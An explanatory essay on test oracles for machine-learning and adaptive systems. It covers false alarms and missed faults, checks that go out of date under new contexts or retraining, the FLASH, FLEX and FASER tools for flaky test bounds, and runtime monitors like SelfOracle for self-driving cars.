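# Test Oracles for Machine-Learning and Adaptive Systems in New Execution Contexts

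## Test oracles, execution contexts and the two ways a check can be wrong

In software testing, a test oracle is the rule, program or person that decides whether a system's behaviour in a test was correct. Every test needs one, because running a program on even a million inputs finds very little without a way to judge the outputs. The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining a reliable oracle for a given system. Testers have struggled with this problem in ordinary software since the 1970s, and it gets harder when a system learns its behaviour from data or changes that behaviour while it runs.

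### What happens in a test

A tester chooses an input, works out what the program should produce, runs the program and compares the two results. Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, use "oracle" for whatever predicts the expected result and makes the comparison. In a simple example from Baral and Offutt's *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*, the test gives an addition routine the numbers 2 and 3, and one line of code checks that the answer is 5. If it is, the test passes.

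That line of code is an assertion, an executable true-or-false condition on a program's state. Taromirad and Runeson (2023), in *A Literature Survey of Assertions in Software Testing*, distinguish test assertions from program assertions. A test assertion checks the outcome of one test, as with 2 and 3. A program assertion is part of the program's own source code and must hold on every run, including runs on inputs its author never thought about.

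*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the subject by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a stimulus as anything that can change a program's observable behaviour. This includes configuration settings, database contents, the state of attached devices and sensor readings, as well as the values a tester types in. A response is anything a tester can observe, including running time and power consumption as well as output.

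Barr and colleagues formally define an oracle as a partial function from sequences of stimuli and responses to true or false, meaning that it has no verdict for some sequences. The addition test, for example, has a verdict only for the inputs 2 and 3. They also define a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1, for cases where a firm verdict would take too many resources or where some imprecision is tolerable.

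### Howden's term and Weyuker's objection

Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by the computer scientist William Howden. In 1981 Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, which might be a table, a set of hand-calculated values, a simulation or an informal description of the requirements. The software tester Michael Bolton reproduces the passage on the blog DevelopSense and disagrees with it. Bolton argues that output is correct only relative to some model or principle, and that a calculator that shows the right answer in white digits on a white background is useless. Bolton would rather call an oracle a means of recognising a problem. That probably better describes what a skilled human tester does, but an automated test still has to end in a pass or a fail, and somebody has to choose the criterion for passing.

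Much of the early testing literature assumed that an oracle was available. Elaine Weyuker challenged this assumption in 1982 in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, writing that in many cases an oracle is "pragmatically unattainable". Some non-testable programs are ones that people write to find an answer nobody knows yet. Patel and Hierons put machine-learning algorithms in this group because their purpose is to discover something new.

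The label "non-testable" is slightly misleading, because Weyuker thought such programs could still be tested. Testers can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Cem Kaner's essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* gives the example of multiplying 1.465732 by 2.74312. Few people know the product offhand, but anyone can reject an answer of 7,000,000. This check is a partial oracle, which catches some wrong answers and misses others. Weyuker and Davis also proposed the pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program that a different team writes independently. When the two versions disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison does not show which.

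### Where an oracle's knowledge comes from

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the source of the oracle's information.

- Specified oracles (317 publications) rest on a formal description of what the program should do. A specification of a stack, a pile from which a program always removes the newest item, might state that adding an item and then removing one gives back the original stack, unless the stack was already full. The test carries out the operations and compares the result with the rule.
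- Derived oracles (245) draw on some other artefact, typically an earlier version of the same program. The tester runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and treats a difference as a suspected fault. This assumes that the old version was right and that nobody intended the change. Metamorphic relations, which must hold between the outputs of several related runs, also belong here.
- Implicit oracles (76) use general knowledge about software, for instance that a program which writes past the end of its allotted memory is almost certainly faulty. They need no specification.
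- The remaining 56 publications deal with the case where no automatic oracle exists and a human has to judge. In one experiment, researchers put the question of whether outputs were correct to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. It was feasible, but the workers needed enough documentation to know what correct output looked like.

Even implicit oracles depend on circumstances. Barr and colleagues point out that behaviour that is abnormal for a system in one context may be normal for it in another, and that a crash can be the desired outcome if the system is designed to find crashes.

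Nearly half of the work counted starts from a formal specification, but a learned component seldom has one that covers its task. Felderer and Ramler (2021), in *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems*, explain why. In conventional development, people know the rules first, programmers implement them, and testers check the implementation against them. In machine learning, people supply example inputs with the desired outputs, and an algorithm searches for rules that connect the two. It is usually unclear at the outset whether adequate rules exist. So when a trained image classifier receives a new photograph, a tester has no document from which to derive the expected label.

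The labelled examples are a partial oracle, because they give verdicts only for the inputs they include. Felderer and Ramler note that once the system is in use, it receives values and combinations of values that nobody anticipated.

A single wrong output is also weaker evidence of a fault than it is in a conventional program. A classifier with 99% accuracy errs about once in a hundred runs, and its developers may have accepted that rate in advance. Some researchers have responded with looser checks. Taromirad and Runeson describe approximate assertions, which check that the actual value is within an acceptable bound of the expected one, and "soft" assertions for monitoring machine-learning models. Some strict checks still work without a specification. If a model is supposed to output a probability, a value of 1.7 is wrong whatever the input was.

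### False alarms and missed faults

An oracle can err in two directions. In a false alarm, it rejects behaviour that is correct. In a missed fault, it accepts behaviour that is wrong. Two small programs make the difference concrete. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *OASIs*, a paper on a tool for finding errors in assertions, use a subtraction routine along these lines:

```
result = x - y
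assert result != x
return result
```

Whoever wrote the assertion probably assumed that subtracting y from x always changes the value, which is false when y is 0. With x = 1057 and y = 0, the routine correctly returns 1057, but the assertion fails. A developer who trusted this faulty assertion would look for a bug in subtraction code that works.

The other program returns the larger of two numbers. Here is a simplified version:

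```
if a >= b: max = a
else:      max = b
assert max >= a
return max
```

Suppose a bug makes this routine always return `a`. Given `a = 3` and `b = 8`, it returns 3. The assertion checks whether 3 is at least 3, so the wrong answer passes.

Adding the condition that max is at least b would catch this fault, but the assertion would still be too weak. Jahangirova and colleagues take this stricter assertion and change the program to return −a. For the inputs −1 and −110, the program then returns 1, which passes the assertion because it is at least as large as both inputs, even though it equals neither. The assertion specifies the maximum exactly only if it also requires max to equal a or b.

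One assertion can both reject correct results and accept wrong ones. *Improving Assertion Oracles with Evolutionary Computation* (Terragni, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2021) describes a routine that returns the minimum of x and y, with the assertion that the minimum is less than x. When x is 3 and y is 5, the routine correctly returns 3, but the assertion fails because 3 is not less than 3. If a fault makes the routine return y + 1 whenever y is the smaller number, then it returns 8 when x is 9 and y is 7, and the assertion passes because 8 is less than 9.

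Checks on larger programs go wrong in much the same ways. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) mentions an oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, although 1.3334 is accurate enough for the application. Oracles often miss faults because they check only some of the outputs. Baral and Offutt examined 93 automated tests that had each made a program fail visibly, and 28 of them still reported a pass. Among the tests written by full-time professional testers, 9 out of 17 did. These numbers are too small to conclude that professionals do worse than students, but they suggest that experience doesn't prevent testers from writing oracles that miss visible failures.

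Researchers usually call these errors false positives and false negatives, but they disagree on which is which. Jahangirova and colleagues count an alarm as a positive, so their false positive is a false alarm, while Baral and Offutt count a passed test as a positive, so their false positive is a missed fault. Anyone comparing error rates across papers has to check the definitions first.

### Reachable, expected and accepted states

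*An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2019) defines the two errors with three sets. The definitions use a program P, the set I of starting states it may receive (its inputs, in the examples here), and the point in the code where the assertion is. A state is the collection of values the program's variables hold at that point.

- R, the reachable states, contains every state that P can be in at that point after starting from some member of I.
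- E, the expected states, contains the members of R that are correct, meaning that an error-free version of the program would reach them too.
- A, the accepted states, contains the members of R for which the assertion is true.

The false alarms are the correct states that the assertion rejects, E − A, and the missed faults are the incorrect states that it accepts, A − E. An oracle is complete when E lies inside A, which rules out false alarms, and sound when A lies inside E, which rules out missed faults. A perfect oracle is both complete and sound, so A = E.

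Each state of the subtraction routine has the form (x, y, result). The routine has no fault, so every reachable state is correct and E = R. Of these states, the assertion rejects only those of the form (x, 0, x), which make up E − A, so it is incomplete. It is trivially sound, because this program has no incorrect states for it to accept.

The faulty maximum routine always returns a, so its reachable states have the form (a, b, a) and are correct only when a is at least b. The assertion "max is at least a" is true in all of them, so A = R, and A − E consists of every reachable state in which b is larger than a. The assertion is therefore complete but unsound. If the program were correct, A − E would be empty and the assertion's weakness would stay hidden, which is why researchers looking for missed faults insert faults on purpose.

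It is easy to make an oracle complete or sound if it doesn't have to be both, since one that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. Staats and colleagues report that, in practice, testers design most oracles to be complete, and few oracles are sound. For example, an oracle that observes only some of the outputs or stored data misses any fault that shows up only in the rest.

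The definitions also depend on a perfect standard of correctness, which is rarely available. Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness relative to a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, and concede that it is unknowable outside trivial cases. Staats and colleagues measure correctness against an idealised specification, which may differ from the requirements anyone wrote down. E therefore helps us reason about an oracle's errors, but we can't write it out for most software as we can for a routine that finds a maximum.

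### Execution contexts and adaptive systems

The same assertion can be right in one setting and wrong in another. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* repeats an example from the testing consultant Doug Hoffman, in which a test checks that a network printer prints a page within one minute. During the test, another computer sends the printer a long document, so the page comes out late and the test fails even though the printer worked correctly. Hoffman's explanation is that no one can fully specify the state of a system at the start or end of a test, because too many variables might matter.

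An execution context is the inputs, environment, users and surrounding software under which a system runs. In the printer example, this includes the other computer. An adaptive system changes its own behaviour during operation, either by adjusting to its surroundings or by continuing to learn from the data it processes. Conventional software changes when developers release a new version, and they can revise the tests at the same time. Felderer and Ramler observe that many AI-based systems instead evolve at run time. The behaviour under test can therefore change without a release to prompt developers to revise the tests.

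Context affects the three sets through R, because the reachable states depend on which inputs can arrive. The subtraction assertion raises no false alarms as long as no caller passes zero.

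## How a fixed check goes out of date in a new context

When a developer reuses the subtraction routine in a program that sometimes passes zero, the routine's assertion starts to raise false alarms, although neither the routine nor the assertion has changed. A check can also go out of date when people want different behaviour from the system, when the system changes, or when the sensors or test software that supply the check's readings change.

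### Four routes

Two more sets help to keep these changes apart. Let C contain every state that is correct according to the intended behaviour, whether or not the program can reach it, and let K contain every state for which the assertion is true. A state includes the program's inputs, as before. Then:

```
E = R ∩ C        A = R ∩ K
```

If C and K disagree about some state, the disagreement does no harm until that state becomes reachable.

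- New inputs enlarge R, and the states they add may include some on which C and K disagree. Tests before release are a weak protection against this. Felderer and Ramler point out that such tests rely on historical data, which does not fully represent future data, and that they cannot reproduce some problems of real environments, such as data loss.
- A change in the intended behaviour moves C while the code stays the same. If a shop lowers its threshold for free delivery from £50 to £40, an old assertion that a £45 order includes a delivery charge now accepts the wrong bill and rejects the right one. Bolton's post on DevelopSense lists an outdated reference document among the ways an oracle can mislead.
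- Retraining or self-adaptation changes the program, so the same inputs lead to different states. A retrained braking system might brake a fifth of a second earlier than it used to, which may be perfectly safe and still fail a test that specifies the old moment.
- A change in the sensors or test software moves K. If a speed sensor switches from miles to kilometres per hour, a check that the reading stays below 70 starts to reject a car doing 50 miles per hour. The test software can also disturb what it measures: in one benchmark for AI agents, the grader left a database altered.

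If K = C, then A = E for any R. An assertion that captures the intention exactly therefore stays correct under new inputs and retraining, because both change only R. For subtraction, `result == x - y` is such an assertion. The assertion `result != x` agrees with C only on the states that were reachable when no caller passed zero for `y`. It was fitted to those conditions, and testing under them could not have distinguished the two assertions. Similarly, a goal that a system learned from examples can match the intended one in training and diverge elsewhere. Even an exact assertion fails when C changes or when the assertion's readings change.

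Most real checks are fitted, because testers can rarely write out C. Testers can improve a fitted check, but the formal account of how to do so does not cover adaptive systems. Jahangirova and colleagues describe testing as a cycle in which developers revise the program and testers refine its assertions, and they place oracle improvement within a single cycle, "for a fixed P". While the program and its inputs stay fixed, E does too, and testers can adjust the assertion until A matches E. An adaptive system can have a different P after every adaptation, without a release to start a new cycle. An assertion that was perfect in March may raise false alarms in April, and the March evidence of its quality applies to the earlier program.

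### A lane check at roadworks

Here is an invented example. A self-driving car has the check "stay within the marked lane". In ordinary traffic the check is perfect: the car is in a correct state exactly when it is inside its lane. Then the car reaches roadworks, where cones direct traffic across the old markings for part of the way. Suppose that 1,000 states occur there:

| | Inside the marked lane (check accepts) | Outside the marked lane (check rejects) |
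|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 300 |
| Wrong | 100 | 0 |

In the 300 correct states outside the lane, the car follows the cones. In the 100 incorrect states, it keeps to the old lane and drives into the closed part of the road. So E has 900 members and A has 700. There are 300 false alarms (E − A), a third of all correct states, and 100 missed faults (A − E), which is every fault. A developer who investigated every alarm would find nothing wrong with the car and would miss all the states in which it was in danger.

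Switching the check off at roadworks removes the 300 false alarms but still misses the 100 faults. A better check would be "stay within the lane that traffic must currently use", which gets all 1,000 states right. However, someone or something has to work out which lane that is, and this may be as hard as the driving task itself. If the check relies on the car's own camera software for this, one mistake in that software can put the car in the wrong lane and also stop the check from detecting it.

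Whether the intention changed at the roadworks depends on how we state it. If it was always "drive where the road layout directs you", the roadworks only brought new inputs, and the lane check, which had been a good substitute for the intention, stopped working. If the intention was "stay within the marked lane", the right answer changed.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

Machine-learning researchers make this distinction with probabilities, where x is an input and y is its right answer. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes, but the right answer to each input stays the same. In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, so some inputs now have a different right answer.

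A small example of the first kind comes from AllenNLP, an open-source library for language processing. One of its tests generated a random list of predictions and true labels, computed their AUC, and compared the result with another library's. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones, so it has no meaningful value for a list without positives. The random generator occasionally produced such a list, and the test failed. Dutta, Shi and colleagues reported the failure in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications* (2020) and agreed with the developers that the code was behaving as expected. They kept the assertion and changed the test so that at least one label is always positive. The test therefore no longer covers lists without positives, which users of the library can still supply.

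A fixed check can go out of date because the correct answer changes. Bulgaria replaced the lev with the euro on 1 January 2026, so a test that accepts only "lev" as the answer to a question about Bulgaria's currency became wrong that day, even though the question and the system under test stayed the same. The test now passes question-answering systems that give the outdated answer and fails those that give the current one.

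The two changes call for different repairs. When the inputs change, testers need to add new labelled examples, but the old ones remain valid. When the right answer changes, some of the old labels become wrong, and collecting more data from the same period adds more wrong labels. This matters particularly for learned systems because, as Seca (2021) notes in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, the data is the oracle, and it does not always represent the problem correctly. Changed answers are also harder to detect, because a run-time monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs will miss them when the inputs look the same as before.

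### Numerical bounds and random training

Tests of machine-learning software often check a number against a bound. A typical test creates a small dataset, trains a model on it and checks the model's accuracy with an assertion such as `accuracy > 0.9`. Developers mostly choose the bound by intuition.

Many training algorithms process examples in a random order or make other random choices. One test in garage, a toolkit for reinforcement learning, trains a program to play a simple game and requires an average score above 20. The algorithm sometimes picks a random move, so the score varies between runs and occasionally falls below 20. Testers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same version of the code. Flaky tests are common in ordinary software too. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) cites a report that about 16%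 of Google's tests were flaky.

The random numbers used in a run are effectively an extra input that the tester did not choose. A developer may run the test ten times and set a bound that accepts all ten results, but the eleventh run may reach a state that none of the first ten did. If the bound is an accuracy of 0.9 and correct code falls below it in one run out of fifty, a team that runs the test twenty times a day will see a false failure about every two and a half days.

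Developers can remove the variation by fixing the seed, the number that determines the sequence of "random" numbers. In PySyft, a library for privacy-preserving machine learning, a test checked that a model's error was lower after training than before. It failed occasionally because a few rounds of training don't always reduce the error. The developers then fixed the seed at 42, cut the number of rounds and asserted that the final error equals 0.18085284531116486. The new check is tied to that seed and number of rounds. It will pass on every run until someone changes the code in a way that alters the sequence of random numbers, and it provides no evidence about any other seed.

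### Estimating the spread with FLASH

Dutta and colleagues studied how developers dealt with flaky tests in projects built on four frameworks for machine learning and probabilistic modelling. They found 75 past bug reports and code changes about such tests, and in 45 the cause was randomness in the algorithm. Developers most often adjusted the bound, in 15 cases. They set a fixed seed in 12 cases and removed or disabled the test in 10.

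The team then built FLASH, a tool that finds flaky tests by running them under many different seeds. It first runs a test 30 times and records the value that the assertion compares with the bound. To decide whether 30 runs are enough, it compares the average of the first 10% of the values with the average of the last 50% and divides the difference by its standard error. If the result is below 1, the values have stabilized. If not, FLASH adds ten runs at a time, up to about 500. It then uses the recorded values to estimate the probability that the assertion fails. FLASH doesn't change the bound, but it reports the spread of the values, which developers can use to choose a new one.

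FLASH worked on 17 of the 20 projects that Dutta and colleagues tried. Those 17 projects had 3,166 assertions, of which 32 failed at least once. Eleven of the failures revealed unreported flaky tests, and developers confirmed ten of them. The other 21 came from the researchers' own set-up or from tests already known to be flaky. Eleven is probably an undercount, since most assertions produced the same value on every run. Dutta and colleagues suspect that the developers had fixed the seeds, which FLASH does not override.

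They therefore removed the seeds from two projects and tried again. In geomstats, a geometry library, one test picks a random point in a space and checks that the point belongs to it, with a tolerance of 0.000001. The test passed when the library ran on NumPy, which uses double precision by default, but sometimes failed on TensorFlow, which uses single precision. The intended behaviour was the same in both cases, and only the numerical software under the program and its check had changed. The developers agreed to widen the tolerance to 0.0001. The developers of PsyNeuLink, the second project, refused a wider bound. Their test used one exact seed, and they had needed to update its expected value several times, but they wanted to investigate every failure themselves. That is a reasonable choice for a team with enough time, because a wider bound could hide a real fault.

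### Resetting the bound with FLEX

Dutta, Shi and Misailovic (2021) went further in *FLEX* with a tool that calculates a new bound and rewrites the assertion. Their main example is a test in pyPESTO, a library for estimating parameters. The test draws 1,000 values with a random algorithm and measures how far their distribution is from the correct one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The assertion required a distance below 0.1, but it failed in 17 of 500 runs on unchanged code.

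The largest distance in the researchers' sample was about 0.15. Using this as the new bound would be unwise because the next run might exceed it. A bound of 1 would almost never fail, but it would be useless as a check. The developer needs to estimate the probability of values that nobody has seen yet.

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use for floods and financial analysts for market crashes, provides one. FLEX uses a method from it called peak over threshold. It picks a high threshold T, discards every result below T and looks at how far the rest exceed it. For a large class of continuous distributions, whatever their overall shape, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution when T is high enough. If X is the result of a run and y is an excess over T, then:

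```
P(X − T ≤ y | X > T) ≈ 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)    if ξ ≠ 0
P(X − T ≤ y | X > T) ≈ 1 − exp(−y/σ)            if ξ = 0
```

The scale σ measures how spread out the excesses are, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large ones become rare. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible value. If it is zero, the tail falls off exponentially. If it is clearly positive, the tail is heavy, so very extreme results remain plausible and a bound that covers them may be too loose to be useful.

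FLEX starts with 100 runs and adds 50 at a time, up to 3,000, until a statistical test shows that the formula fits the excesses adequately. It then computes a bound that a run of correct code will satisfy with probability c, which the developer chooses. In the exponential case, if a share p of all runs exceeds T, the chance that a run exceeds T + y is p·exp(−y/σ). Setting this equal to 1 − c gives the bound T + σ·ln(p / (1 − c)). With p = 10% and c = 99.9%, the bound lies about 4.6σ above T. For an assertion like `accuracy > 0.9`, the same calculation applies to unusually low values.

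For pyPESTO, FLEX estimated the 99.9% bound at 0.2 and the 99.99% bound at 0.3. The researchers proposed 0.2, and the developers adopted it. The estimate was calculated from only 100 runs, and the results of one million further runs were consistent with it.

FLEX proposed a change for 28 of 35 flaky tests from 21 projects. Only 19 of the changes were new bounds, 17 from the fitted tail and 2 from resampling the most extreme observed values. The other 9 made the test software repeat a failed test. In the remaining 7 tests, the developers' bound was already looser than the one FLEX calculated. Dutta and colleagues submitted 19 changes to the projects. When the paper appeared, the projects' developers had accepted 9, rejected 6 and not yet decided on 4.

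### What a wider bound stops detecting

FLEX's calculation assumes that the code is correct. It therefore treats every result it observes as correct and moves A outwards until nearly all of them lie inside. If the code has a fault, this procedure adjusts the check to accept it.

That nearly happened in hummingbird, a Microsoft library. One test compared a model's predictions with those of a converted version and allowed differences of about 0.00001. FLEX calculated a new tolerance of 3.27. A tolerance that large made the developers suspicious, and they found a real bug in their code. In gensim, a library for analysing text, FLEX dealt with failed tests by repeating them. The failures turned out to come from a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of several parallel processes finishes first.

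Retrying a failed test weakens it much as widening its bound does. If correct code fails 3.4% of the time, as in pyPESTO, allowing a second attempt cuts that rate to about 0.1%. But a fault that makes a single attempt fail 70% of the time is then caught only 49% of the time.

In *FASER*, Xia, Dutta and colleagues measured this loss by inserting faults into code. One of their examples is a test in cleverhans, a library of methods for fooling machine-learning models with slightly altered inputs. The test measures how often a model keeps its original answer despite the attack, so a low value means the attack works. The assertion requires a value below 0.5, but the highest value in 100 runs of the correct code was 0.24. They then changed a minus sign to a plus, which made the attack less effective by giving it a bad starting point. The results stayed below 0.5, so the test still passed.

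Their tool, FASER, looks for a bound that catches as many inserted faults as possible while correct code still passes at least 99% of the time. Because results vary, it measures detection as a probability. For each inserted fault it runs the test 100 times and counts how often the result breaks the bound, and the average over all the faults is the test's mutation score. In the cleverhans test, the trade-off looks like this:

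| Bound | Mutation score | Estimated pass rate of correct code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (developers' choice) | 77% | above 99% |
| 0.29 (FASER's choice) | 88% | 99% |
| 0.18 | 95% | 84% |

Some results can come from either correct or faulty code, so any bound will raise some false alarms or miss some faults, even if the distributions of correct and faulty results are known exactly.

Xia and colleagues examined 87 tests from 22 projects and found 23 with bounds that they could usefully tighten. Tightening them raised the average mutation score of these tests from 36% to 52%. One test, in the dialogue library ParlAI, had caught none of the inserted faults before its bound was tightened. The selection excluded tests that failed even occasionally, so we shouldn't conclude that a quarter of all such tests are too loose. The scores are probably too high, since they leave out inserted faults that did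 not noticeably change the results.

I take these figures as a warning against resetting bounds automatically. The developers of deepchem, a chemistry library, told Xia and colleagues that they had chosen loose bounds because false alarms had wasted so much of their time. Their choice is understandable, but teams see the time they lose to false alarms and usually don't see the harm from faults they miss, so those that go by experience alone will tend to set bounds too loosely.

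A well-chosen bound can also go out of date. The developers of PyMC, a library for probabilistic modelling, adopted one of FASER's tighter bounds. They later changed the source code, which shifted the distribution of results. The test began to fail, and they had to set the bound again.

### Retrained models in cars

Fixed checks routinely go out of date for teams that retrain their models regularly. Berglund, Grube and colleagues studied this problem in *Test Maintenance for Machine Learning Systems* (2023) at Zenseact, a Swedish company that writes software for self-driving cars. They interviewed nine employees from five teams for about an hour each, and examined six internal discussions about failures and the histories of eight tests.

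At Zenseact, machine-learning teams train the models that detect objects, and separate "feature teams" write the functions that act on the detections, such as emergency braking. The feature teams' tests run the whole chain. Some required the car to intervene at a particular moment in a recorded or simulated scene. After retraining, the model might recognise an obstacle slightly earlier or later, and the test would fail even though the car still met its requirements. Finding out whether a fault or an outdated oracle had caused the failure was slow, because the machine-learning teams did not know what the feature required and the feature teams could not see why the model had changed.

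Developers usually updated a test by changing its tolerance. They updated one test 14 times in nine months, and 13 of those updates changed the tolerance. In five of the eight tests, at least 70% of the updates were tolerance changes. Hardware differences, as well as retraining, could make a test fail. One test kept failing for some colleagues, who were running it on different hardware, even after the team had widened its tolerance.

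For one test, developers measured braking distances with a car that carried a high-precision GPS receiver and derived the acceptable range from those measurements. They never had to change that range. This fits the argument about exact checks, since a range based on how a car should brake depends less on the current model than one based on what the model did last time. But this is a single test, only five months old, and such measurements can be too expensive or impossible to make.

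Berglund and colleagues recommend tolerant oracles for learned systems. For example, a test might accept an intervention within 200 milliseconds of the 20-second mark instead of requiring it at exactly 20 seconds. They warn that too wide a tolerance hides faults, and for safety-critical systems they prefer a strict check, even if it needs some extra maintenance. Early in a project, when the model is still imprecise, a team may have to accept results outside the tolerance. It should keep this temporary allowance separate from the acceptable range, or the allowance can become the standard without anyone noticing.

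Some Zenseact developers wanted to replace fixed limits with statistics over many scenes. Others objected that a model can improve on average but get worse in one scene, a danger that Seca also describes. Berglund and colleagues conclude that teams need both, with separate checks for critical situations such as emergency braking.

They also recommend testing a feature without the live model, by feeding it detections the team recorded earlier. The feature then receives the same input every time, so an exact check works again. But the recordings reflect the model that produced them, so after a major retraining the team has to make new ones, or it will be testing the brakes against the output of a model the car no longer uses.

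## Recognising an unfamiliar context while the system runs

Developers usually learn that a check is out of date when a test fails, and they then have days to decide what to do, but a self-driving car that reaches unexpected roadworks must respond within seconds. Some researchers therefore add a monitor, which they call a self-assessment oracle, that runs alongside the system and continuously estimates whether it can handle its current context. Unlike a test oracle, which evaluates behaviour that has already happened, this monitor evaluates the situation, ideally early enough to prevent a failure.

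### The PRECRIME loop

The European Research Council funded PRECRIME, a project built around such oracles, from 2019 to 2024. Its leader was Paolo Tonella, a software testing researcher at the Università della Svizzera italiana, and its name comes from the police agency in Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, which arrests murderers before they kill. The project's aim was to find and fix a fault before it causes a failure in use. Tonella, in *The Research Challenges of the ERC Project PRECRIME*, describes a loop:

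1. A self-assessment oracle monitors the running system and estimates its confidence in the current context.
2. If confidence is low, a tool builds a model of the new context and compares it with the contexts that testers have already covered.
3. A test generator creates and runs tests for similar contexts. Tonella calls this anticipatory testing.
4. Property adaptation finds where the existing checks fail in the new context and changes them to suit it, using tools that find and repair faulty assertions.
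5. If the tests expose a fault, a repair tool writes a patch, validates it and releases it.

Writing and validating a patch takes far longer than driving into roadworks, so the loop mostly helps the next car. The first car has to slow down, stop or hand over to a human. If the monitor misses a dangerous context, neither the patch nor the first car's response starts.

Tonella proposes this formula for the monitor's estimate:

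```
confidence = (1 − novelty) × (1 − failure probability)
```

Novelty measures how far the current context is from those the system has met before, from 0 (familiar) to 1 (completely new). Failure probability is the chance that the system will misbehave in this context. Suppose a car trained in sunshine copes well with snow. If novelty is 0.9 and failure probability is 0.05, its confidence is (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.05), or about 0.1. If a badly trained model is about to miss a bend on a sunny road, novelty might be 0.05 and failure probability 0.8, so confidence is 0.19. A high value of either factor can therefore cause an alarm by itself, and the harmless snow gets a lower confidence score than the dangerous bend.

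That may be reasonable if the alarm only starts more testing, since nobody has yet checked how the car behaves in snow, but it is harder to defend if the alarm stops the car. The formula may also count the same danger twice, because novelty often makes failure more likely. The slides do not specify how to measure either factor, and the first of the project's four challenges Tonella lists is estimating confidence before anyone can judge the behaviour.

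### How SelfOracle works

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) tested the project's first worked-out monitor, SelfOracle, on simulated cars whose neural networks had learned to stay on the road by imitating human drivers. SelfOracle measures only novelty and does not look inside the driving network. It needs no examples of failures, which is useful because unexpected conditions are by definition missing from the training data.

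The monitor's main part is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. The code is too short to hold every detail, so the network learns to rebuild the kind of image it practises on and does worse on others. The researchers trained it on camera images from ordinary sunny laps. During a drive it rebuilds each new image x as x′, and SelfOracle computes the average squared difference between the two:

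```
d(x, x′) = (1 / (W·H·C)) · Σ (x[c][i,j] − x′[c][i,j])²
```

Here W and H are the image's width and height in pixels, C is the number of colour channels (usually three), and the sum runs over every pixel in every channel. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and each rebuilt value is wrong by 0.2, the reconstruction error is 0.04.

Next, SelfOracle needs to know which errors are unusually large. It takes the errors from normal driving and fits a Gamma distribution to them, a skewed curve for quantities that are never negative:

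```
f(d) = β^α / Γ(α) · d^(α−1) · exp(−βd)
```

The gamma distribution's shape α and rate β are the values that make the observed errors most likely. Stocco and Calzana chose this distribution because a sum of squared, normally distributed errors approximately follows it. In their example, α is 15 and β is 392, so the average error is α/β, or about 0.038.

The user then chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε for normal conditions. The threshold θ is the error that a normal image exceeds with probability ε, or θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F is the cumulative Gamma distribution. With the fitted values above, 1% gives a threshold of about 0.065, and 5% gives about 0.056. Since the calculation uses only normal images, it controls false alarms in normal driving but does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

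Finally, SelfOracle averages the last k errors and compares the average with the threshold, so one odd frame does not stop the car. Suppose k is 10, the normal error is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.065. A single frame with an error of 0.2 raises the average only to 0.056. If the error jumps to 0.09 and stays there, the average crosses the threshold at the sixth frame, so at 10 frames a second smoothing delays the warning by about half a second.

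### How many alarms an hour

Stocco and Calzana mention 1 in 10,000 as an example of an acceptable rate. A camera that takes 10 frames a second takes 36,000 an hour, so at that rate an average of 3.6 normal frames an hour would exceed the threshold.

This average is the same whether or not the frames are independent, but independence affects how the alarms are spread out. If the frames were independent, the driver would get an alarm about every 17 minutes and have only a 3% chance of an hour without one. But consecutive video frames are almost identical. If an odd shadow typically keeps the error high for 20 frames, the same rate amounts to one interruption every five and a half hours. The maximum-likelihood fit also assumes independent errors. Thousands of near-identical frames contain much less information about rare errors than thousands of separate scenes, so a threshold far into the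 tail is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests.

### What SelfOracle predicted

The researchers tested SelfOracle in the Udacity simulator, a program for training and testing self-driving cars. They used three driving models, three tracks and eight conditions, for a total of 72 two-lap simulations. One condition was normal sunny weather, and the others were a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with rain, snow or fog. Their intensity rose and fell over a period of 60 seconds.

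Evaluating the alarms required an ordinary test oracle to decide which drives had gone wrong. This oracle could not check individual steering angles, because the best angle in a new scene is generally unknown and several may be acceptable. It therefore counted only crashes and departures from the road, which the simulator detects automatically. An alarm counted as a prediction if it fell in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the misbehaviour.

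These are the results for the variational autoencoder, one of the two best versions:

| Chosen rate ε | Misbehaviours predicted | False alarms in normal conditions | False alarms in altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% (405 of 526) | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% (294 of 526) | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but its detailed results give a rate of 4.6% at that setting. The rates are per three-second window, and an hour contains 1,200 windows, so 4.6% would mean roughly 55 false alarms an hour on a sunny day, which no driver would tolerate. A rate of 0.2% would mean two or three an hour, but at that setting the monitor misses 44% of misbehaviours. Stocco and Calzana add that below 1% the detection rate also falls close to zero, so a rate like 1 in 10,000 was not feasible.

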